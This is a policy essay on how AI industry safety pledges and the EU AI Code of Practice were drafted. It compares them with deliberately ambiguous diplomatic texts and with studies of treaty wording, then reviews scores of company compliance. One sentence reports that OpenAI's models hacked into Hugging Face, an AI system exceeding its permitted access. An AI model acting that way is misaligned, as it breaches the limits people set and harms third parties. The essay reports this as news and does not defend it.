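Trump gave a state dinner for Xi Jinping on Thursday 24 September 2026. The guests included Zuckerberg, Huang, Altman, Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai, according to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026). Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. The idea for the Joint Commitment came out of their conversation, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*.

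Zuckerberg then talked to Huang, wrote a draft and sent it to other executives before their lunch with Trump the following Tuesday. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Huang helped gather support, and also describes Politico's account. Politico's five sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

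So the sponsor didn't write the first draft, though it had a chance to change it. Five days is very little time for six rival companies to agree on when each will hire an auditor and what the auditor should examine, which supports haste as the reason for the missing dates. The dates that the companies accepted in December came from a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan doesn't report who proposed them, but the pledge lost no signatures when they were added.

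Zuckerberg told reporters outside the White House that the pledge was "an accord that the whole industry could come to". For any of the pledges, this is the closest thing to a drafter's admission that the text was written to be widely acceptable. Someone who wants the whole industry to sign has to guess what the least willing company will accept and draft accordingly. If the guess is right, no company objects, and the first draft already contains only weak commitments. Comparing drafts would therefore miss some of the influence of reluctant companies.

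Zuckerberg, who drafted the pledge, was also a reluctant party, if Semafor's sources are right about May. Within four months he had gone from helping to stop a government order to writing a voluntary pledge. This fits what Times reporters suggested in 2023, that companies use such standards to forestall or shape legislation. But he may equally have changed his mind over the summer. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and after that a pledge on internal controls was easier to defend than no pledge.

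Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Their reasons are not public. Both companies had signed the Seoul text, which has a rule for stopping development that the Joint Commitment lacks, so strictness alone is unlikely to explain why they didn't sign the new pledge. The other six went ahead without them, so neither company had a veto.

### The EU Code, draft by draft

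Unlike the pledges, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a public drafting record. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, with further duties for the most capable models. The Code explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards. Nearly a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups could comment. The European Commission published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

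Two of the safety clauses changed a good deal:

| Clause | First draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Four: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | The same four, plus a process for identifying others |
| Outside scrutiny before release | Independent expert assessment, in general terms | An outside assessment of the model's risks, unless the model was safe enough by stated criteria | Outside tests of the model, with two stated exceptions |

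Civil society groups lost out when the list was cut from six risks to four, because they wanted checks for discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to stay compulsory. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act complained to the Commission in March 2025 that the drafters were making those checks voluntary. The final process for finding further risks requires companies to consider fundamental rights, but each company decides which risks it then has to treat as serious.

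Industry groups wanted less outside scrutiny and safety groups wanted more. The final Code commits companies to less than the third draft did, because outside evaluators test a model instead of assessing all its risks. But it is quite precise about when a company may skip the testing. The company may do so if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The phrase "where appropriate" in the Paris Call also allows exceptions, but it gives outsiders nothing to check.

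Incident reporting also became more exact. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code requires an initial report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms. The drafting involved a thousand participants, more than fifty times the number of Seoul signatories. They could comment but not veto, which is probably why having so many of them did so little to loosen the wording.

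Companies had some influence on the process. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two lobbying watchdogs, complained in April 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs while civil society had far less direct access. Google and Meta had both publicly attacked the drafts.

### Who signed the Code, and why

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had roughly two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the copyright rules in particular.

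A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does, which brings more paperwork and closer attention from a regulator. The Commission has promised signatories a simpler way to show compliance, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. A company that refuses a voluntary pledge like the White House's usually faces only some bad publicity.

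Mistral's behaviour shows how strong this incentive can be. In early July 2025 its chief executive and other European business leaders asked the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years, but the company signed the Code within weeks.

Meta signed the White House and Seoul pledges, refused to sign the Code, and then, through Zuckerberg, wrote the Joint Commitment. It may accept loose texts and reject exact ones, or it may have been put off by the Code's copyright rules or the fines tied to it. xAI accepted the most demanding safety text discussed here but rejected the rest of the package, which suggests that copyright was a real obstacle for some companies. Precise safety clauses therefore lost the Code perhaps one major signature.

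### What the records can and cannot settle

In both negotiations with known drafts, over the EU Code and the June order, the demands got smaller as the drafts changed: 90 days became 30, six risks became four, and an assessment became a test. The wording stayed exact or became more so. This supports the idea that reluctant companies make texts less demanding, but not the idea that they make them vaguer. However, governments could impose both texts or back them with law, so they did not need wording that everyone could read in their own favour. A sponsor that depends on signatures might well have made the same clauses vaguer.

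The Code also helps explain why companies set their own risk thresholds. Its drafters had months of expert help, legal backing and no need for unanimous consent, yet they still let each company define the level of risk it considers acceptable. Competition law is a poor explanation because each company makes its commitments to the Commission, not to its rivals. More likely, nobody could yet defend a common number, although the drafters may simply have followed the Seoul commitments.

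The reported facts suggest that the Joint Commitment is loosely worded because it was written in haste by a drafter who wanted a text everyone would sign. Those facts come largely from anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted Zuckerberg to get the credit or the blame. It is not possible to tell who weakened what in the 2023 White House text or in the Seoul and Paris texts. No quarrels over them have been reported, but that is not evidence that there were none. The 2023 drafts may become public first. Under American law, people can start requesting the Biden White House's records in January 2030, although a president can keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years after leaving office.

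## Diplomatic evidence: constructive ambiguity and the effects of firm and flexible treaty language

Diplomats wrote deliberately loose texts long before AI companies did, and some of those texts are old enough for historians to know how they turned out. The records are also better than those for the AI pledges. In several cases they show what each side wanted, why it accepted the wording and what it did afterwards.

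Writers usually credit the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state who mediated between Israel and Egypt after the war of October 1973. Israeli troops had surrounded Egypt's Third Army, and Israel refused a UN demand to return to the lines of 22 October. The two sides agreed that November to begin talks "to settle the question of the return to the October 22 positions", as part of a wider separation of forces under the UN. Egypt thought this required Israel to return to those lines, while Israel thought it was required only to discuss separating their forces. Two months later they signed a disengagement agreement under which Israeli troops withdrew beyond the October lines, which made the disagreement irrelevant.

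Kissinger was more critical of ambiguity when the Soviet Union used it. *Diplomatic Ambiguity* (Pehar, 2005) quotes an earlier book in which he complained that Soviet leaders borrowed the West's language and distorted its meaning to make the other side hesitate.

Pehar calls a passage ambiguous only if it has at least two incompatible meanings and its context doesn't help the reader choose between them. Ambiguity is diplomatic when it serves a diplomatic purpose, typically by temporarily meeting conflicting demands.

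Much of the loose wording in the AI pledges fails this test because it is only vague. The 2023 fact sheet's line about releasing model weights and the Paris Call's two conflicting passages on outside evaluation are better candidates for constructive ambiguity.

### Resolution 242: a missing "the"

In June 1967 Israel captured the Sinai peninsula and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. That November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, under which a lasting peace should include the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied" in the war. The English text has no "the" before "territories". The French text, which is equally official, has "des territoires occupés", which normally means "from *the* occupied territories".

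The Arab states and the Soviet Union wanted Israel to leave all the territory it had captured, and they could cite the French version and the preamble, which rules out acquiring territory by war. Israel and the United States wanted room to revise the old borders, and they could cite the English version and a later clause on every state's right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries". Pehar adds that the resolution was too short to specify which side should take which steps.

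The delegates knew about the disagreement when they voted. India's representative said for the record that India understood the text to mean total withdrawal. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who had sponsored the resolution, replied that only the text would be binding.

The wording gave all sides a text they could later cite in negotiations. Egypt and Israel based their 1979 peace treaty on it, and Israel had left all of Sinai by 1982. The parties still dispute which of the two readings applies to the West Bank and the Golan Heights, almost sixty years after the text was written. Pehar reports that historians also disagree about who gained from the ambiguity. Some think it helped Israel deceive the United States, while others think it helped the United States support Israel's continued occupation.

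The conflict is about land and security, so the missing "the" can't be blamed for all of it. A clear text would probably have failed to pass, leaving the parties with no common text. But the ambiguity let each government tell its public that the Security Council was on its side, which can't have made compromise easier.

### The Good Friday Agreement: who had to disarm, and when

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 set up a government in Northern Ireland to be shared by unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The hardest subject was decommissioning, the disposal of paramilitary groups' weapons. The parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to achieve it within two years of the referendums on the agreement, and "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement".

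David Trimble's Ulster Unionist Party held that the IRA, the main republican paramilitary group, had to start disarming before its political ally, Sinn Féin, could take seats in the government. On the day of the agreement, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave Trimble a separate letter, not part of the agreement, that supported an immediate start to disarmament. Sinn Féin argued that it was not the IRA and had promised only to use its influence, and that no clause made disarmament a condition of taking office. It could also read "overall settlement" as linking disarmament to other changes, such as police reform and the withdrawal of British troops.

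Either Trimble or Sinn Féin would probably have walked out without this wording. Within six weeks, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland and 94% in the Republic had approved the agreement.

The parties then spent years on the argument they had postponed. The shared government didn't start work until December 1999, and London suspended it ten weeks later because the IRA had not begun to disarm. The two-year deadline passed in May 2000, and the IRA first put weapons beyond use in October 2001 and finished in September 2005. Another suspension lasted from 2002 to 2007, although its immediate cause was an allegation of republican spying. Trimble had told unionist voters that the agreement would bring disarmament, and in 2003 his party lost its lead to a rival that had opposed the agreement.

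The ambiguity caused serious problems, but disarmament did happen. An independent commission under a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, was responsible for verifying it, so the parties never had to agree on whether it had happened. The commission couldn't order anyone to disarm or decide whether disarmament had to come before taking office. The two governments and the parties settled that question in several further rounds of talks.

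### The Paris Agreement: "shall" and "should"

In the final draft of the Paris climate agreement, on 12 December 2015, Article 4.4 stated that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should" continue to strengthen their own efforts. American lawyers noticed the difference that afternoon. "Shall" would have legally required developed countries to have such a target, and President Obama would then probably have needed the Senate's consent. The Senate had voted 95–0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not poor ones.

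Secretary of State John Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not accept the word "shall". An official then read the hall a list of technical corrections, including a change from "shall" to "should", and the conference adopted the text.

A developed country can still read the sentence in Article 4.4 as a recommendation with no legal force, while a developing country can read it as the standard for judging rich countries' plans. The second reading is possible because, under the article as a whole, rich countries are still expected to have absolute targets and the others are only encouraged to move towards them. The two sides therefore disagree less about what "should" means than about how much it matters. This makes Article 4.4 only partly a case of constructive ambiguity. It is closer to the lowest-common-denominator drafting described earlier, because one party couldn't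 accept a duty and the others gave it up.

The change let Obama join in September 2016 without a Senate vote, and the agreement took effect two months later. One drawback was that a later president could reverse the decision just as easily. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A Senate vote might not have prevented this, since presidents have also withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties. But Obama would very likely have lost such a vote, so the realistic alternative was an agreement without the United States.

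Climate negotiators have many such devices. In *Climate Change Agreements*, Bellinger (2016) recommends Sue Biniaz's paper on "Punctuation and 30 Other Ways" in which negotiators have resolved their differences. Biniaz was the State Department's top environmental lawyer for more than twenty-five years.

### When ambiguity helped

In each case the parties knew what they disagreed about, had to keep dealing with each other, and had some later process for settling the meaning, although that process was weak for Resolution 242. The table shows whether the AI pledges meet the same conditions.

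| Text | Dispute that the parties had identified | Must they keep dealing with each other? | Process or body to settle the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 242 | How much territory Israel must leave | Yes, as neighbours | A UN envoy who could only mediate |
| Good Friday Agreement | Whether disarmament must come before office | Yes, in a shared government | A commission to verify disarmament, and further talks |
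| Paris Agreement | Whether rich countries' targets are a legal duty | Yes, at yearly conferences | Conferences that write detailed rules; new national plans every five years |
| White House, 2023 | Open release of weights, which the detailed text avoids | With the government, but hardly with each other | None |
| Seoul | None on record | Loosely, through later summits | Later summits, with no power to interpret the text |
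| Joint Commitment | None on record | Yes, in regular meetings on standards | Those meetings, and a White House task force |
| Paris Call | Open release; perhaps outside evaluation | No | None, beyond a promise to explore a mechanism for incident reports |

The Joint Commitment comes closest on process, but the companies due to be audited would themselves settle the meaning of "audit" in its regular meetings, whereas the paramilitaries did not appoint the disarmament commission.

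A subtler problem is that companies signing a pledge may not have identified what they disagree about. In Northern Ireland, the parties knew which sentence was in dispute. If six companies have never discussed what an auditor should look at, they haven't postponed a specific disagreement and have no reason to return to the question. Their wording is vague rather than constructively ambiguous, and the diplomatic cases give no reason to expect it to become clearer.

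Pehar, in *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?*, argues that a conflict between readings of an agreement is really a conflict between beliefs, and that only shared beliefs can reliably end it. Shared beliefs may be easier to reach in AI than in peace negotiations, because companies that disagree about whether a model is dangerous can run experiments on it, and the evidence might bring them closer together. But experiments won't settle a disagreement about who should bear the cost of a delay.

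A body with the authority to clarify an ambiguous text may be unable to do so if its members are split. *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021) examines the deliberate use of redundancies, contradictions and imprecise terms in Security Council resolutions on the use of force. A central example is Resolution 1441, which in November 2002 gave Iraq a last chance to disarm and warned of "serious consequences". The United States and Britain went to war four months later without a second resolution, while France and Russia maintained that they needed one. The Council had the authority to clarify its text at any time, but could not agree on a clarification while its permanent members disagreed about the war.

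Waiting can also make clarification harder. Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, studied how Israel and Jordan carried out their water agreement. When politics or water supplies were unstable, the parties treated each unclear term as part of a much larger quarrel, which made it much harder to clarify. Once a disagreement passed a certain threshold, it could quickly become an open conflict. Similarly, companies that sign an AI pledge would do better to define a term such as "serious incident" beforehand than to argue, with lawsuits pending, over whether it covers an event that has just happened.

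### Who gains from an unclear clause

Pehar collects many warnings that ambiguity favours the strong or the dishonest. François de Callières, an early writer on negotiation, thought a party that wanted another war could find its pretext in a treaty's unclear terms. Fred Iklé thought the vague Yalta declaration of 1945 had made it harder for Washington to oppose the Soviet takeover of Poland. The psychologist Herbert Kelman wrote that the ambiguities in the 1993 Oslo declaration between Israel and the Palestinians had made agreement possible but also favoured the stronger party, which was better placed to resolve them to its advantage.

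Pehar considers this view of ambiguity incomplete because it ignores how parties can reason their way to a common meaning. But Kelman's point is hard to dispute for the AI pledges, because each company's reading stands unless someone successfully challenges it. The public resembles the weaker party at Oslo, except that it didn't take part in the negotiations.

### How governments treated firm and flexible wording

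Case histories can't show what a government would have done if the wording had been firmer. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) came much closer by studying the Paris Principles, which are unrelated to the Paris climate agreement or the Paris Call. The Principles, part of a UN General Assembly resolution and not binding on anyone, call on every country to set up a national human rights institution and describe how to design it. Such an institution is an independent public body that investigates abuses or advises on laws.

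The researchers call wording firm if it is precise, compulsory and unconditional, and flexible if it is vague, optional or conditional. A duty to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical is firm. A duty to destroy "substantial quantities", to make efforts to destroy 1,000 tons, or to destroy 1,000 tons where national security allows would be flexible. Most of the loose wording in the AI pledges is flexible in this sense, including every use of "as appropriate".

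They listed 22 safeguards that such an institution might have and recorded which ones 107 countries adopted:

- Eight have firm wording in the Principles, such as a basis in law and the power to investigate.
- Nine have flexible wording, such as the power to hear individual complaints and the exclusion of government representatives.
- Five do not appear at all, such as protecting the institution's leaders from dismissal without cause.

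A second legal scholar sorted the safeguards independently and put 21 of the 22 in the same groups.

Studies usually struggle to isolate the effect of wording because negotiators tend to write firm clauses for easy duties and flexible ones for hard duties. States may keep the firm promises only because they are easier. The Paris Principles largely avoid this problem because they were drafted in an unusual way. Fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days in October 1991. Most of them didn't represent governments, and hardly anyone expected the workshop to produce a text. Four representatives of human rights institutions, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote a draft behind the scenes. It appeared on the last day, and the meeting adopted it without debate. Two years later the General Assembly endorsed it unchanged and without a vote.

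The drafters worded some safeguards flexibly largely because they knew little about Latin America's human rights ombudsmen, who commonly had those safeguards. One participant recalled that "we didn't have Google".

Linos and Pegram also checked whether the firm safeguards were easier to adopt. Institutions that existed before the meeting had 63% of the firm safeguards and 64% of the flexible ones. Experts who rated the difficulty of each safeguard from 1 to 5 gave the two groups almost identical averages, 2.54 and 2.53. They rated the firm safeguards somewhat more important, at 4.5 against 4.0, but they did so long after the Principles had become the standard, which may have influenced them.

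The table gives the estimated chance that an institution had a given safeguard.

| Safeguards | Authoritarian states, before | Authoritarian states, after | Democracies, before | Democracies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm wording | 65% | 81% | 65% | 76% |
| Flexible wording | 64% | 44% | 65% | 64% |

Democracies and authoritarian states both adopted more of the firm items. Democracies adopted about as many of the flexible items as before, while authoritarian states adopted far fewer. Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments wanted to appear to meet the international standard without creating a powerful watchdog, so they adopted what outsiders could easily check and did less on the rest.

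The comparison over time involves different countries before and after 1991, so the researchers treat it as tentative. They are more confident about a comparison among countries that set up institutions after the meeting. These countries had a 55% chance of adopting a safeguard that the Principles omitted and a 74% chance of adopting a firmly worded one. Flexible wording made no detectable difference compared with omitting the safeguard. The gap between omitted and firmly worded safeguards was much wider in authoritarian states (42% and 81%) than in democracies (60% and 73%).

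Chile shows how a flexible clause can do harm. Nearly every country in Latin America had an institution that could hear complaints from individuals. While Chile was designing its own institution, created in 2009, a government minister argued that the power to hear complaints wasn't indispensable under the Paris Principles. A UN representative objected that Chile's would be the only such institution in the region without it. The government left the power out and still took pride in following the Principles. Human rights advocates, who would normally want a country to apply an international standard strictly, had to argue against strict application.

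An AI company could use a joint pledge in the same way. If it already tests its models during training and its executives want to save money, they could justify cutting those tests by pointing out that the Seoul text includes them only "as appropriate". Before the pledge, they would have needed their own reason to cut them.

The finding rests on 22 safeguards in a single text, so a few unusual items could matter more than the large number of countries suggests, although the researchers got similar results when they left out outliers. They measured the legal design of institutions, not whether anyone's rights improved. They also think their result for flexible wording may not apply to agreements that governments negotiate more carefully, because a government that has helped to write a clause may feel more bound by it. The same caveat applies to any AI pledge that the companies helped to draft,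 such as the Joint Commitment.

If companies behave like the authoritarian governments, they should comply well with exact duties, such as setting up a bug bounty, and poorly with vague ones, such as sharing information. But that pattern alone wouldn't show that the wording caused the difference, because the companies may have accepted exact wording only for duties they found easy.

### Does precision keep countries away?

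Firm wording also has a drawback if it reduces the number of signatories. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan might have set up human rights institutions sooner if the text had been looser. For most of the other countries without one, civil war or dictatorship was a more likely obstacle than the wording.

In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) studied this question using 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006 and controlled for how long it had been open, its subject and whether it dealt with a shared global resource. They treated depth as several separate features of a treaty, so their concept is broader than the extra effort that a pledge requires.

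| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more | Yes |
| Help for any member to comply | 79% more | Yes |
| Help for developing countries only | 648% more | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer | Yes |

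Countries were less willing to join treaties with exact targets, as the theory predicts. Monitoring and enforcement didn't seem to deter them, although the theory predicts they would. The researchers had expected secretariats to attract members by providing advice and expertise. They suggest this didn't happen because treaties with their own secretariats may be more ambitious.

The effects multiply in their model, so a treaty with specific targets and a dispute procedure would attract only about 10% fewer countries than one with neither (0.70 × 1.29 ≈ 0.90). A treaty with specific targets and help for any member would attract about 25% more than one with neither. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had targets, monitoring, enforcement, a dispute procedure and help for developing countries, and 164 countries had ratified it.

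Dispute procedures were popular mainly in treaties that sent disputes to an existing outside body such as the International Court of Justice. Even a cautious signatory has reason to accept such a procedure, because clarifying unclear terms protects it from unfair accusations, though the body could also rule against it. A company worried about how journalists will read a clause in a pledge might likewise prefer an agreed interpreter to none.

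The 30% figure is uncertain. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers found that specific targets had only a small negative effect, which was not statistically significant. A numerical target also tends to make a treaty both more demanding and more exact, and their yes-or-no coding can't separate the two. Countries may therefore be avoiding the effort a target requires rather than its exactness.

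The study also examines treaties only after their terms were negotiated. Negotiators may have already softened targets to attract members, so Bernauer and colleagues think they have probably underestimated how much specific targets deter countries from joining. They also can't rule out that much of the monitoring and enforcement was too weak to deter anyone. Even so, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a later paper on the world trade system, reports that the few studies comparing treaties in this way have found little support for a trade-off between depth and breadth. It gives Gilligan's explanation, that members of the same treaty can have different duties.

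A sponsor of AI pledges could therefore keep the wording precise and offer companies something in return for signing. Most frontier developers don't need money, but they may want legal protection for sharing safety information, access to government experts, or an easier way to show that they obey the law. The EU's Code of Practice already offers signatories an easier way to show compliance.

### Companies are not states

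All this evidence comes from governments, and AI companies differ from them in ways that pull in both directions.

Companies compete directly. If Chile sets up a weak human rights institution, Peru loses nothing. But if one developer reads "appropriate testing" to mean two days and its rival reads it to mean two months, the rival loses sales, and its managers will ask why they are being so strict. Flexible clauses may therefore weaken faster among companies than among governments. Firm wording might also work better among companies if, like Anthropic, they are willing to hold back when their rivals do. Similarly, Linos and Pegram expect the effects of treaty language to be at least as large in fields where states can respond to one another's breaches, which is hard to do over human rights.

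A company can also withdraw from a pledge and carry on its business after some criticism, whereas Israel and Egypt will remain neighbours and the parties in Northern Ireland have to share a small territory whatever they sign. The difference is one of degree, because states can leave agreements too, as the American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement show. A company that has signed a vague pledge doesn't need to withdraw, because it can quietly reinterpret its promise.

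Companies also do not usually have to negotiate again. The climate conferences meet every year whether or not a particular government wants them to. The December talks on the Joint Commitment took place because the White House and six companies chose to hold them, and a future administration could lose interest.

Companies are easier to deal with than governments in other respects. They are far fewer than the 107 countries in the human rights study, so one researcher could read every safety framework and ask every developer how it interprets a clause. A chief executive who signs a pledge can also order staff to carry it out, whereas diplomats may negotiate an agreement that another ministry must carry out years later under a different administration.

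Outsiders can test a company's released models and read what it publishes, but its internal controls, unreleased models and training runs are private, and most of the Joint Commitment concerns these. The human rights study, by contrast, relied on the founding laws of public institutions, which are generally open to anyone. Even if all the commitment's clauses were firm, outsiders might be unable to check some of them in the way that seems to have made firm wording work for human rights institutions.

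Linos and Pegram suspect that letter grades helped. A network of human rights institutions gave an "A" to members with all the firmly worded safeguards, and the grade brought little more than status and speaking rights at some UN bodies. Someone could grade AI companies with similarly small rewards. The grader would need clauses firm enough to assess, and would need access to companies' internal information to assess some of them.

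AI development also moves much faster than diplomacy. The IRA took more than seven years to disarm after the Good Friday Agreement, and most people in Northern Ireland would probably still say the deal was worthwhile. But a frontier developer replaces its best model several times in two years, so if companies take even two years to agree on what "independent evaluation" means, each will have released several models under the reading it prefers.

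## Compliance scores: what companies did after signing

Researchers have scored how well companies kept the White House commitments, and have counted and graded the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. The two newer pledges have no compliance record yet, because none of the Joint Commitment's deadlines has passed and the Paris Call is less than a month old.

The White House scores don't fit the prediction, drawn from the human rights study, that companies would keep exact promises better than vague ones. But the scores measure what companies disclosed as much as what they did.

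### The White House scores

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024 and ignoring leaks and press reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of the answers and settled those in discussion with their co-authors.

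The companies met 256 of the 480 indicators, or 53.3%.

| Signed | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | OpenAI, 83.3% | Inflection, 36.7% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | IBM, 53.3% | Adobe and Stability AI, 36.7% |
| July 2024 | 1 | 13.3% | Apple | Apple |

Some figures in Wang and colleagues' paper are inconsistent. The average for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks in the detailed scores because, to the researchers' knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models. The text also gives Palantir and Scale AI 36.7% each, but their detailed scores are 46.7% and 40%. The second group's average of 44.6% is consistent only with the detailed scores.

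The gap between the first two groups probably has more to do with the type of company than the date it signed, so it may not mean that a pledge attracts less committed companies as it grows. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the second group's average. Forum membership also directly earned companies two of the 30 points, because the researchers accepted it as evidence of sharing information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

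### Were the exact promises better kept?

The table sets each commitment's average score beside the precision grade given earlier.

| Commitment | Precision | Average score | Indicator most companies met | Indicator fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | High | 34.4% | Add AI to an existing bug bounty (7 of 16) | Create a bounty, contest or prize (4) |
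| 3. Protect unreleased weights | Fairly high | 22.9% | Security for weights (5) | Insider-threat programme (2) |
| 6. Report publicly on new models | Fairly high | 64.3% | Capabilities (16) | Safety evaluations; adversarial testing (5 each) |
| 1. Red-team models | Medium | 35.4% | Use outside experts (8) | Cover all the listed risks (2) |
| 5. Label AI-made sound and images | Medium | 92.2% | Label images; build detection tools; work with peers (15 each) | Label sound (14) |
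| 2. Share information | Low | 53.1% | Join a forum (16) | Share with government (2) |
| 8. Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | Low | 35.4% | Support research (9) | Help citizens understand AI (0) |
| 7. Research societal risks | Very low | 54.7% | Advance safety research (12) | Empower trust and safety teams (2) |

Companies met 49.0% of the 12 indicators in the three most exact commitments and 48.9% of the 11 in the three loosest. Both sets include indicators with very high and very low scores. For example, every company joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic (12.5% of the companies) had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

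A score of 0 means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only commitment 6 required companies to publish such evidence. Companies also have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, since the details could help a thief. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to its customers, but it scored 0 on whether it had an insider-threat programme because no public evidence linked one to its own AI systems. The low average for commitment 3 may therefore reflect secrecy more than a failure to protect weights.

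Commitment 6 largely avoids this problem, because a company that publishes nothing has broken it. Compliance with its seven indicators varied widely. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed inappropriate uses, but only five published safety evaluations covering severe risks, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. The indicators are about equally exact, so differences in wording can't explain such a large gap. The pledge lets companies withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible, and it has no such exception for adversarial testing, but both scored the same. A more likely explanation for the gap is that a list of capabilities also serves as advertising, while test results cost money to produce and can embarrass a company.

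Some companies also gained points from commitments that didn't apply to them. Half of the companies make no models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave them full marks for commitment 5. The other eight still averaged about 84%. Without those automatic points and Palantir's three points for model weights, the overall score falls from 53.3% to about 50%.

The scoring was too harsh on at least one commitment. A company can keep commitment 4 either by creating a bounty for AI flaws or by adding its AI systems to an existing programme, but the researchers scored the two options separately. Adobe took the second option and got half marks for a promise it had arguably kept in full. If either option is enough, 8 of the 16 companies complied, and the score for this commitment rises from 34.4% to 50%.

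The pledge may also not have covered every model that the researchers scored. They judged each company on its flagship model, which for Microsoft was Phi-4, a model designed to be small. The July scope covers only models more powerful than the industry's best, so Phi-4 would probably have been exempt from most of the concrete duties.

Too many other factors influence the scores to tell whether exact wording helps. The scores do suggest that exact wording isn't enough when a duty is burdensome or when nobody outside the company can see the result.

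### Whose standard?

Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as compliance with a vague clause before they could score any company. They wrote more specific criteria as disagreements came up. The table shows four of these criteria.

| Promise | Standard that the researchers applied | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | A named team with enough resources and authority | OpenAI scored 0, since its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but no such team |
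| Help citizens understand AI | A lasting programme covering AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact | A $2 million education fund from Microsoft and OpenAI didn't count, because it covered only capabilities |
| Advance AI safety research | Research, or tools for safeguards and safety evaluations | OpenAI's safety framework counted, but Adobe's research on fairness didn't |
| Help meet society's greatest challenges | Work for public benefit, beyond funding | Amazon's commercial services for drug development didn't count, but Scale AI's partnership on international security did |

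These choices are reasonable, but a more generous scorer might reasonably have accepted OpenAI's committee and the education fund. A low score on a vague clause therefore can't establish a breach, because the company can reply that the pledge didn't include the scorer's standard. Meta, for instance, says it kept the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information that companies shared beyond what was public. The pledge asks companies to "work toward information sharing" and doesn't specify whether published material counts.

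Assessors can also disagree about precisely worded clauses. A year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported the complaint and treated the exclusion as a failure to keep the pledge. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its bounty, saying that OpenAI had expanded it to cover model issues. OpenAI may have changed the programme between the two assessments, but the document Wang and colleagues cite is from 2023, before the complaint.

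Stein-Perlman also noted that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He told Transformer that even a bounty that excludes many model issues "arguably complies". The clause clearly requires companies to have a bounty without specifying exactly what it must cover.

Specific wording did help critics in another case. The July text lists self-replication among the risks to test for, so Stein-Perlman could point out that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested instead for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor. By contrast, when a whistleblower alleged that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week, critics had no clause to cite, because the pledge sets no minimum for how long or how thoroughly a company must test.

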